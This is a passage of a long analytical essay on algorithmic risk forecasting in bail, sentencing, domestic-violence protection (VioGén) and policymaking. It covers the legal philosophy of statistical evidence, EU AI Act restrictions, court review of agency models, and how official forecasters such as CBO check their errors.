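*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the city's risk tool, matching each judge's release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the paper compared those decisions with releasing the 70% whom the tool rated safest. This kept judges from looking worse just for being lenient.

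The judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to override at random. The Dutch training podcast's comparison of officers' judgment to a coin toss roughly fits these judges, but nobody had shown that it fit Dutch probation officers.

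The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They seem to have made better use of information it didn't have, and in a survey they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk people after handling the case of someone else who had been arrested for serious violence while on release. A rule against overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court could instead score each judge's overrides and show that judge the results.

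The study by Angelova and colleagues seems to conflict with the one from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the PSA would have led to needless bail more often than the judges' own decisions did. But the PSA recommended bail at a lower level of risk than the judges did, so some of the extra errors come from the county's policy on when to recommend bail. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference, so their study is a better test of whether judges or an algorithm forecast better. The Dane County result is more relevant to a court deciding whether to follow the PSA's recommendations as they stand.

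Judges can also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist, studied Kentucky cases in which some judges received a recommendation as well as a risk score. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, but McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions hadn't changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

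Fear of blame can make judges harsher too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the election.

### VioGén

Spain's police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers ask her questions and enter the answers, and the software produces a risk level that determines how much protection she gets (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025). Officers can raise the level, but Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, reports that they kept the software's rating in 95% of cases.

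Officers may have agreed with many of those ratings anyway, but a 95% rate means few mistakes could have been corrected, and a rating that is too low can be fatal. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 747* records that Lobna Hemid's husband murdered her after VioGén rated her risk as low. It also reports that 247 women had been killed since 2007 after an assessment, and that in a review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

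The ratings could have been useful despite those 55 deaths, because most women assessed may have had low ratings. If 85% of them were rated negligible or low (an invented figure), women with higher ratings were more than four times as likely to be killed. If the share was 56%, the same as among the 98 killings, the ratings didn't distinguish women who would be killed from the rest. Even that comparison would understate VioGén's accuracy if police protection saved some of the women with high ratings, because their survival would make those ratings look mistaken.

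Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) introduced a new protocol. The old system had five risk levels, and the lowest meant that police had detected no risk. The new one has four, from low to extreme, each with mandatory protective measures, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026). Dropping the "no risk" label was sensible for women who had just reported violence, but it protects them only if police also do more for those rated low risk.

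In March 2026, Madrid's regional government called for another revision because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are far too few to show whether the new protocol is better or worse than the old one.

The police could test how well officers catch wrong ratings without waiting for more deaths. They could add practice cases with deliberately wrong ratings to officers' training and count how many the officers correct. They should also count how many correct ratings officers change, because an officer who rejected every rating would catch all the errors but also reject every correct rating.

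### Trials, staged rollouts and monitoring

A vendor doesn't need to run a trial to show that its tool forecasts well. But if the vendor or an agency claims that using the tool will reduce crime, jail populations or racial disparities, it should have to run one, because good forecasts often fail to produce those benefits.

Until someone runs a trial, nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms defendants, so it is too early to object that a trial denies half of them a useful tool. A county that gives the tool to everyone is also experimenting, but without a comparison group.

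Ideally, the trial should assign whole courthouses at random as well as individual cases. In Dane County, the same officials handled cases with and without the scores. They could have learned from the scores which facts to look for and then looked for them in every case, which would hide some of the scores' effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how such responses can distort a trial's results.

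A trial can also test whether high-risk people are the right ones to help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in which a model scored about 27,000 people who had been booked into jail in Johnson County over three years. A mobile crisis team then contacted people from the high-risk and medium-risk tiers without knowing who was in which, while a random control group received no outreach from the trial. If outreach helps the medium-risk people more, the county will know to stop sending the team to the people with the highest scores first.

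When a statute requires every court to adopt a tool, a staged rollout is more practical. The state can randomly choose which counties start first and compare them with those still waiting. Kentucky could have done this in 2011, but it made the scores mandatory statewide and introduced other reforms at the same time, which made their effects harder to separate.

Monitoring has to continue after either kind of test, because a one-year trial in Kentucky would have missed most of the decline. Each year, courts should publish how often and in which direction judges depart from the recommendations, and what happened to the people they released. Monitoring alone may be enough for a tool that only saves clerks time and doesn't change what judges see.

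Randomized trials can take longer than planned. Researchers in Dane County planned to deliver their final report in April 2022 (Access to Justice Lab, 2018) but delivered it in January 2024. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) had announced that the county would use the PSA in all eligible cases from January 3, 2020, so the tool had been in full use for four years when the report arrived. A language-model vendor would have replaced its model several times in that period. A court testing a language model should keep assigning cases at random through each update and measure outcomes that arrive quickly, such as missed hearings within three months. It should also decide before the trial starts what result would make it stop using the tool.

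The organisation that benefits from a tool should pay for the trial but shouldn't choose the researchers. Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA, partly funded the Utah analysis. Under its earlier name, it also funded the validation study *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020). The Utah researchers still reported that the tool's value was ambiguous, so the funding doesn't seem to have secured a favourable result. But a funder can also influence the evidence by choosing which tools and places researchers study.

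A small charge for each score would avoid this. At €5 per score, the charge would raise €220,000 a year from a tool used as often as OxRec. An independent research office could spend the money on trials and publish every result. If a legislature makes a tool mandatory, the state should pay the charge, since a poor county can't refuse to use the tool.

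## Whether a group statistic can justify a ruling about one person

A randomised trial can show that a tool improves bail decisions on average. A defendant can accept that result and still object that the judge is treating him according to what other people did. On this view, no level of accuracy would justify doing so. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this objection since the 1970s, mostly using cases about past events rather than predictions.

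### Gatecrashers and buses

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo for which the organiser sold only 100 tickets. He sues one spectator, John, for not paying. Nobody saw John come in, and the tickets had no names on them. The chance that John is a gatecrasher is 90%, and a plaintiff in a civil case normally needs only more than 50%. Yet most people think the organiser should lose. If he could win against John, he could win against every spectator, including the 100 who paid. (The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the original case in 1977, with 499 paying spectators instead of 100.)

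In a similar puzzle, made famous by the law professor Laurence Tribe, a bus causes an accident, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus Company runs most of the buses in the area. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions. In one, the company owns 70% of the buses. In the other, a witness who is right 70% of the time identifies the bus as a Blue Bus. The chance of a mistake is 30% either way, but courts accept the witness's testimony and usually reject the market-share evidence. Ross, a philosopher who surveys the proposed explanations for this reluctance, reports that psychologists have also found it in experiments.

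The puzzle comes from a real accident. At about 1 a.m. on February 6, 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Smith to swerve into a parked car. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. The state's highest court ruled against her because a private or chartered bus could have been there instead. Spalding (1945) wrote for the court in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her claim somewhat, but that proof required "actual belief" in its truth.

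In the scoring terms used earlier, the 90% in John's case is calibrated but has no resolution, because every spectator gets the same probability. A risk score is better because it separates higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. But it can't distinguish between people with the same score, so the puzzle remains for them.

### What the statistic lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks group statistics lack a causal link to the fact at issue. She starts from the premise that a jury shouldn't impose liability if its verdict would be right only by luck. To avoid that, the jury needs evidence that in some way guarantees the fact, and evidence does so when it has the right causal connection to the fact.

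She imagines a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs and one unidentified cab causes a crash. If a witness says the cab looked red, a red cab would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab's drivers had got drunk at a company party that evening, the party could explain the crash. Red Cab's share of the cabs doesn't explain the crash or any trace it left, so a jury that relied on the share alone would be right only by luck.

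A higher probability doesn't solve the problem. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently fire shotguns at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. The man who fired 95 pellets is 95% likely to be the killer, but Thomson would still hesitate to convict him of murder rather than attempted murder.

Thomson accepts some statistics as evidence about a particular case. For example, if a company's workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the company's refusal to hire the plaintiff. She doesn't claim that witnesses are more reliable than statistics, and she points out that the evidence in the Winthrop case contained no statistics.

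Enoch and colleagues offer a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket can't know from the odds alone that it lost, but they can know from reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if there is a one-in-a-million chance of a misprint. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. The finding against John fails this test because the court would have made it even if he had paid.

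Some philosophers conclude that verdicts require knowledge. They argue that a court asserts John didn't pay when it finds him liable, that nobody should assert what they don't know, and that odds alone don't give knowledge. Enoch and colleagues deny that this argument can justify legal rules. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge, while the other uses all the evidence and convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, and the second does seem the obvious choice.

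Their own reason for distrusting bare statistics is about incentives. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and the penalty for gatecrashing is $200. If the court relies on the 90% figure, everyone inside pays the penalty, so John would pay $200 if he gatecrashed and $250 if he bought a ticket. If the court relies instead on a witness who is right about 90% of gatecrashers and 90% of ticket holders, John would pay an average of $180 if he gatecrashed and $70 if he bought a ticket, which gives him a reason to buy one.

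### DNA and toxic chemicals

DNA evidence is a good test of these explanations, because courts accept a match even though its value depends on a statistic about how rare the profile is.

The causal account can explain why a sufficiently rare match is evidence about one person. Thomson imagines a witness who saw a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder. If one man in ten million fits that description and there are a billion men, about 100 fit it, so each has only a 1% chance of being the killer. But if the description is so rare that the defendant is almost certainly the only person who fits it, it is evidence about him in particular. A DNA profile works the same way. The source's cells caused the laboratory result, and if only one person has that profile, the cells came from that person.

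DNA evidence also passes the sensitivity test, because the laboratory probably wouldn't have found the defendant's profile if he hadn't been the source. Enoch and colleagues add that a match doesn't weaken deterrence, because a potential criminal can rarely know in advance whether DNA from the scene will match his own.

The knowledge account has more trouble, because a juror who relies on a tiny chance of a coincidental match looks rather like the person holding the lottery ticket. Its defenders can reply that the laboratory result is more like the newspaper, but then the connection between the evidence and the fact is what justifies relying on the result, and appealing to knowledge adds little.

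*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples to both of the other accounts, and argues that they wrongly imply that a wrongful conviction must always be somebody's fault. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss 2022) argues that statistics can be enough for liability or even a criminal conviction.

Courts already rely on group statistics in some cases. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points to lawsuits over dangerous substances. Suppose a disease normally affects 10 people in 10,000 but affects 25 in 10,000 workers exposed to a chemical. About 15 of the 25 sick workers, or 60%, would not have fallen ill without the exposure, but nobody can tell which ones. That is the same probability as in Thomson's Red Cab case.

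The incentive argument can explain the difference fairly well. The chemical company can avoid liability by not exposing its workers, but John can't change the 90% by buying a ticket. When a public body chooses its rules, incentives seem to give it a better reason to distrust a statistic than a theory of knowledge does.

### From past guilt to future risk

The explanations apply differently to bail decisions than to John's case. John either paid or didn't, but when a judge sets bail, there is no fact yet about whether the defendant will miss his hearing.

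A missed hearing next month can't cause any evidence today, but Thomson also accepts evidence that helps to cause an event or shares a cause with it. A one-way ticket abroad, dated the day before the trial, would clearly qualify. Three missed hearings last year may have the same cause as the next one, such as heavy drinking. A postcode is much harder to connect to a missed hearing in either way. Her test would therefore allow only some of the facts that go into a risk score.

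The score fails the sensitivity test because it would be the same whether or not the defendant was going to turn up. That failure matters less for incentives than it did in John's case, because the defendant still has a reason to attend if the court punishes people who don't. Counting past missed hearings in the score also gives people a reason not to miss their first one.

A judge only has to find that a defendant has a 40% risk of missing his hearing, not that he will miss it, which nobody can know. A good validation study can support a finding of 40% risk. Some laws explicitly require a finding about probability, as the Texas law in *Barefoot v. Estelle* did. Statistics therefore suit forecasts better than they suit verdicts. But it is less clear in what sense the 40% is a fact about this defendant.

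### What one person's risk means

In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that courts can learn almost nothing about an individual from risk tools. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) were violent again. Hart and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group, but 3% to 91% for any one member. They called the individual margins "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

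They got the wider range from a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a sample, keeping the 35% but changing the sample size from 116 to 1. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that no such sample could exist, because one person can't be 35% violent. The same method would give a range of 5% to 95% for the chance that a fair coin lands heads on its next toss, although that chance is exactly 50%.

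Imrey and Dawid distinguish two meanings of a person's risk. "Individualized" risk is the rate among people who share the characteristics the tool measures. "Individual" risk is the person's own tendency, which also depends on characteristics nobody has measured. A risk tool estimates only the first. Imrey and Dawid show that ordinary follow-up data can't reveal the second.

Suppose 60% of a group reoffend. Every member may have had a 60% chance of reoffending, or 60% may have been certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. In either case, if researchers pick two members at random, there is a 36% chance that both will reoffend, a 48% chance that only one will and a 16% chance that neither will. Even a larger sample can't distinguish the two cases as long as each person has only one recorded outcome.

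Researchers could distinguish a person's own risk from the group's rate by observing each person many times, as they can with migraines. But nobody would repeatedly release a man to count how often he attacks someone. Imrey and Dawid conclude that a valid margin of error for his individual risk can't exist without such data, so it makes no sense to complain that the margin is too wide.

The group's rate can still be useful. If someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, most people would want the police to consider acting, even though nobody could say whether he would do it. More data also make the estimate of that rate more precise. If the fifth category had 11,600 people instead of 116, and the same share were violent again, the confidence interval would shrink from 27%–44% to about 34%–36%.

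More data don't settle which group to use. Dawid, in a passage quoted in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), warns that a risk calculated from a group "will depend on the choice of background variables". Suppose 10% of people over 60 reoffend, and 50% of people with five convictions do. For a man of 65 with five convictions, a tool that uses only age gives a risk of 10% and one that uses only convictions gives 50%, and both can be perfectly calibrated. A tool that uses both facts should do better, but there is always another fact to add. Each addition makes the group smaller, until it contains only him and there are no past outcomes to count.

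A court can prefer the tool with the better overall record. But two tools with equally good records may still put the same man on opposite sides of a threshold, and Imrey and Dawid accept that there may be no objective reason to choose between them. In that case, the judge should see both scores, because one score alone would not show how much the result depends on the choice of tool.

### Punishment, bail and treatment

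Suppose two men commit a burglary together. One has a 50% risk of reoffending and the other 20%, because the first is younger and unemployed. If the judge gives the first man an extra year in prison because of his higher risk, that year is based on how often other young, unemployed men reoffended. He did nothing that his partner didn't do, he can't change what those other men did, and he may be one of the half who would not offend again.

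Enoch and colleagues reject the complaint that statistical evidence punishes people for belonging to a group. They say a court punishes a person for the crime, whatever evidence it used to convict him. That is a fair answer at trial, but it doesn't work for the burglars' sentences. The court has already established that both men committed the same crime, and one gets an extra year because of the forecast.

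Judges without a risk score still make their own forecasts, perhaps from the same facts about age and employment, as defenders of risk tools can also point out. But that doesn't justify using either kind of forecast to lengthen a sentence. A legislature could instead tell judges to base the length of a sentence on the crime and the offender's own past conduct, and to give reasons that an appeals court can check. Some judges would still let their forecasts influence them, but the law would no longer allow it.

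A judge setting bail has to make a forecast, because the purpose is to get the defendant back to court and protect people in the meantime. Detention before trial isn't meant as punishment, so the question of what the defendant deserves doesn't arise in the same way. But he hasn't been convicted, and if the court detains people with a 30% risk of violating the terms of their release, 70 of every 100 would have complied. The court therefore needs a strong reason to use jail instead of a milder measure such as supervision or court-date reminders.

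The objection is weak when a court uses the score only to offer treatment. If the court offers drug treatment to people with high scores, a mistake means someone attends a few unnecessary appointments. This holds only if people can refuse without a penalty, because jailing them for refusing would make the score a reason for punishment again.

### Uses to exclude outright

Some critics want a presumption against a whole class of forecasts. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. COMPAS is one example. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight applications in detail. In their summary, *AI cannot predict the future*, they report that each of seven criticisms applied to all eight. Two of these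 criticisms are that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions and that the outcome in the data may not be the one that matters.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws, and they provide 27 questions for challenging it. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense, since the developer has the data and chose to offer the tool. The finding is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers chose the eight applications and because criticisms this broad will apply to some extent to almost any forecast, including a judge's.

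The paper's thesis also changed. The 2022 draft called these systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the 2024 published version argues that the approach fails "on its own terms", meaning it doesn't deliver the benefits its supporters promise. A developer could answer the later charge with a trial showing that a system delivers those benefits, but that wouldn't persuade someone who thinks it's wrong in principle to punish people based on a forecast.

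Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The text, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

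The reason, according to the European Commission's *Recital 42* in the Act's preamble, is that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", in line with the presumption of innocence. The recital lists characteristics that can't justify a prediction by themselves, including nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example that police may not predict terrorism from facial features alone, without a human assessment based on verifiable facts.

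The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban doesn't cover area-based crime forecasts that don't profile individuals, or forecasts of administrative offences. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a trivial fact to a profile, because the Commission's guidelines require any additional elements to be real, substantial and meaningful.

Most tools that assess convicted people probably fall outside the ban, because the conviction is a verifiable fact and an officer or judge makes the final assessment. They then count as high-risk systems under the Act, with the duties described earlier. But the exception's wording fits assessing a suspect in a known crime better than forecasting a crime that hasn't happened, although the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as covering reoffending too.

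The ban applies regardless of accuracy, so a profile based only on debt and postcode would be illegal even if it were right 95% of the time. This makes sense if where people live and what they owe shouldn't expose them to police action for a crime they haven't committed, but it would be strange if the ban's only purpose were to prevent mistakes.

### What better data could settle

Better data could make group rates more precise, reduce disagreement between tools and show whether a particular system performs as its developer promises. If a court's only objections to a tool concern these problems, it should ask for the evidence and reconsider the tool when the evidence arrives.

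But records from another thousand rodeos wouldn't show whether John paid, though a camera at the gate might. With follow-up data on a million burglars, a judge could estimate more exactly how often men like the younger one reoffend, but the data couldn't show that he deserves a longer sentence than his partner. A legislature that objects to longer sentences based on group reoffending rates therefore has no reason to wait for a better tool before forbidding them.

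## Forecasts behind legislation and regulation

A legislature debating whether to forbid such sentences can use any forecast it likes. No judge decides what its members may hear, and nobody has to show them that the forecasting method is reliable. A committee could give a language model's five-minute estimate as much weight as a two-year study.

### Why nobody screens what legislators hear

Judges screen expert evidence partly because jurors hear only what the parties present and can't do their own research. Legislators can call more witnesses, commission studies and repeal a law that fails, and voters can vote them out. If judges could keep forecasts from legislative committees, they would also gain a lot of power over which laws pass.

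US courts can strike down a statute, but they rarely examine the forecast behind it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The quality of a forecast therefore has little effect on whether such a law survives in court.

Courts demand more evidence when a law restricts a fundamental right such as free speech. Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise fail. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement by five votes to four, after checking that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California asked for similar deference to its prediction that violent video games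 harm children. The Court refused, since a law that restricts speech because of its content needs much stronger proof. The state's studies showed a correlation at best.

Germany's Constitutional Court has examined legislators' forecasts more directly. In 1979 it ruled on a law that gave workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Employers had predicted that the law would do serious damage. The court held that how strictly it reviews a forecast should depend on the subject, how well anyone could have judged the law's effects, and the interests at stake. It upheld the law because it found the legislature's forecast defensible, but added that legislators would have to correct the law if the forecast turned out to be wrong, which requires someone to check.

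### How US courts review agencies' models

Courts scrutinize agencies more closely than they do legislatures. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people affected by a regulation can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Many of these cases go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, its judges accepted that agencies are "unequipped with crystal balls" and often have to act on uncertain predictions.

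In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide how much sulphur dioxide new coal-fired power plants must remove from their exhaust. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a uniform standard of 90%, but EPA let plants that burned low-sulphur coal remove as little as 70%. EPA used an economic model of the power industry to forecast the effects of both rules in 1995. Forecast total emissions were about 20.6 million tons under both, but EPA's rule would cost $500 million a year less. The model assumed that power companies minimise their costs, so a stricter rule for new plants would lead them to run dirty old plants for longer.

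In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit recognised that a slight change to a key assumption can drastically change such a model's predictions. The court upheld the rule anyway, because EPA had published its assumptions, answered comments, admitted uncertainty and taken responsibility for the decision instead of leaving it to the computer. EPA had also rerun the model with the higher oil prices and lower nuclear capacity that the Sierra Club thought realistic. In that run, the stricter rule resulted in 100,000 tons less pollution and cost an extra $1.8 billion.

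A model must also fit the thing it describes. EPA once had to decide which of 189 air pollutants were especially dangerous in small quantities. Its model treated every pollutant as a gas at 20°C leaving a ten-metre chimney, so it predicted the same concentration for all of them. For MDI, a chemical used to make foam, that concentration was about 100 times the level EPA thought people could safely breathe. But MDI is a solid at 20°C and usually spreads as fine particles. EPA replied that factories probably emitted it at higher temperatures, but offered no evidence.

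In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit threw out the EPA's listing of the chemical MDI, partly because the agency's model had no rational relationship to how MDI behaves. The court accepted that all models simplify and that an agency needn't justify its model again for every chemical. But the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely the court will examine how the agency responds to specific evidence that the model fits poorly.

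An assumption can be reasonable for one date but not for an earlier one. In 1982 EPA limited the lead that small refineries could put in petrol. It treated them all as one average refinery, which made sense only if those with poor equipment could buy ingredients or "lead credits" from the others. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the court upheld the final limit, which gave refineries eight months to prepare, because EPA had good reasons to expect a market in credits by then. It struck down an interim limit that took effect after two days, because nothing suggested that a market would exist that soon. The judges also held that an agency must justify a vital assumption even if nobody objects to it. They called EPA's late release of several supporting studies "highly improper", but still upheld the final limit.

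Under these rulings, an agency has to disclose its data and assumptions early enough for public comment, give reasoned answers to specific criticisms, and show a rational connection between its model and reality. It doesn't have to show that the model's earlier forecasts came true or report the model's error rate, which a judge could ask about under *Daubert*.

A court can miss a large error this way. EPA expected US coal production to reach almost 1.8 billion tons in 1995, more than 70% above the actual figure of about 1.03 billion. That doesn't prove EPA chose the wrong rule, because an error that affects both options equally doesn't change which is better. But the case for the looser rule depended partly on how many new plants companies would build, and nobody had tested whether the model could predict that 15 years ahead.

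Recent rulings are at least as deferential about the modelling itself. In the D.C. Circuit's *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), manufacturers challenged EPA's estimate of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, a gas used to make antifreeze and plastics. EPA estimated that the highest lifetime risk near certain factories was four times the level it generally accepts. Texas's environmental agency used a model that put the risk from the gas about 3,000 times lower than EPA's. The judges gave EPA "an extreme degree of deference" and upheld its rule because EPA had explained each step and answered each objection. At least one of the two models must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the ruling.

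Failing to answer an objection is riskier for an agency. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended EPA's plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state borders. EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, and the Court thought the agency had probably not explained whether its analysis would still hold if some of them dropped out.

Much modelling is never reviewed by a court. McGarity and Wagner, in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, surveyed 30 years of challenges to EPA's models and found that purely internal uses, such as setting priorities, have traditionally escaped review. An AI forecast that leads an agency to drop a proposal early would probably escape it too.

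### Forecasts of what a law will do

Legislators need to know what a law would change, which takes two conditional forecasts, one of what will happen if the bill passes and one of what will happen if it doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be tested.

| | If the bill passes | If the bill fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A | 40% | 40% |
| Forecaster B | 40% | 10% |

Forecast A implies that the bill would not change the chance of a fall in crime, while forecast B implies that it would make a fall four times as likely. If the bill passes, both will get the same score whatever happens to crime, because they differ only in the probability they give to a fall without the bill.

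Even two correct conditional forecasts can mislead, because legislatures don't pass bills at random. For example, legislators may be more likely to pass a policing bill when crime is already rising than when it is stable.

| | Crime already rising | Crime stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the bill passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of more crime next year with the bill | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of more crime next year without it | 70% | 20% |

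Suppose a bill lowers the chance of more crime by ten percentage points, whether or not crime is already rising. But most bills pass when crime is already rising, so the chance of more crime is 50% if the bill passes and 30% if it doesn't. A forecaster who correctly gave those two numbers would make a helpful bill look harmful.

Alexander says that adding the missing facts as further conditions might solve the problem. In the example, a forecaster who also asks whether crime is already rising recovers the ten-point benefit. Ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the list omits an important fact.

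Several companies already sell conditional forecasts from AI, but there is little evidence for them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, the AI systems that did badly on conditional questions seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at these questions than the top superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually.

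The institute is also testing AI on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see both outcomes. The results should show whether AI can distinguish a cause from a correlation, but voters and companies don't follow fixed rules as the game does.

Governments can sometimes test a forecast in real life. In 2008 Oregon had room in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for only some of the roughly 90,000 people who signed up, so it held a lottery. Many people had predicted that insurance would reduce visits to emergency departments because patients could see an ordinary doctor. In 2014 Sarah Taubman and colleagues compared the lottery's winners and losers and found that insurance increased these visits by about 40%.

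### People react to policies and to forecasts

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now known as the Lucas critique: a model built on data from one policy can fail when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour too. Suppose households have spent 30 cents of every dollar from one-off tax rebates. A model trained on those rebates would forecast that a permanent rebate of $1,000 a year will raise each household's yearly spending by $300. But people who expect the money every year may treat it like a pay rise and spend $900 of it.

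A backtest wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model's forecasts are correct for every past rebate. More data on one-off rebates wouldn't help either. A language model can at least reason about how people might respond to a permanent rebate, but that reasoning also needs testing.

Publishing a forecast can also change behaviour. Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in a 2020 paper. Suppose a region has an 80% chance of a water shortage if its water agency publishes no forecast. Residents save water when warned, so every ten percentage points in the published forecast lower the real chance by five. If the agency publishes 80%, the chance falls to 40%, and the forecast looks too high. If it publishes 40% in a similar year, residents save less and the chance is 60%.

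The only forecast that stays correct once people have read it is about 53%, the solution to *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*. If the agency kept replacing its forecast with the latest result, the forecast would gradually approach 53%. But if residents reacted so strongly that raising the forecast by ten points lowered the chance by more than ten points, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

An exaggerated forecast serves residents better than an accurate one. Publishing a 53% chance of a shortage leaves the actual chance at 53%, while publishing 80% lowers it to 40%. An agency that wants to prevent shortages therefore has a reason to exaggerate, even though this would worsen its expected Brier score. It can avoid the conflict by publishing the chance of a shortage at several levels of water use, and later scoring the forecast for the level that people actually used.

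### How official forecasters check their work

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes reviews of its own errors. In January 2001 it projected budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011, but the government ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion. CBO makes these projections as if current law will stay the same, and its 2012 review attributed roughly 70% of the difference to laws that Congress passed later. The rest, more than $3 trillion, came from economic and technical errors.

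Most of CBO's errors are much smaller. A 2015 review of about three decades of revenue projections found that they were too high by an average of about 1% two years ahead and about 5% six years ahead, mostly because recessions are hard to predict. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in these averages, so the error for a single year can be far larger. In May 2022, CBO projected a deficit of about $1.0 trillion for fiscal year 2023. The actual deficit was $1.7 trillion, largely because revenue was about 10% lower than projected.

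CBO can rarely check its estimate for a single law, because the law's effect usually can't be separated from the rest of a much larger budget account. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was a partial exception, because the people who got insurance through its new online exchanges could be counted. CBO forecast that 21 million people would do so in 2016, and only about 10 million did. A 2012 Supreme Court ruling that let states refuse the law's expansion of Medicaid doesn't explain the overestimate. The ruling meant that the law that took effect wasn't quite the one CBO had analysed, but it should have increased the number of people using the exchanges.

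Britain has concentrated on checking models before officials use them. In 2012 the government cancelled its award of a major rail contract after finding mistakes in its calculations, including a confusion between inflation-adjusted and ordinary prices. A parliamentary committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more. A review of the government's models followed, and in 2015 the Treasury published the *Aqua Book*, a guide to producing reliable analysis. The *Aqua Book* gives the jobs of commissioning, doing and checking an analysis to different people. It calls for verification and also for validation, which means checking that the model suits the decision. It recommends more checking where an error could do more harm.

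Following those rules might well have exposed the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch risk tool. But a model can pass every check in the *Aqua Book* and still forecast badly, and the only way to find out is to compare its forecasts with outcomes.

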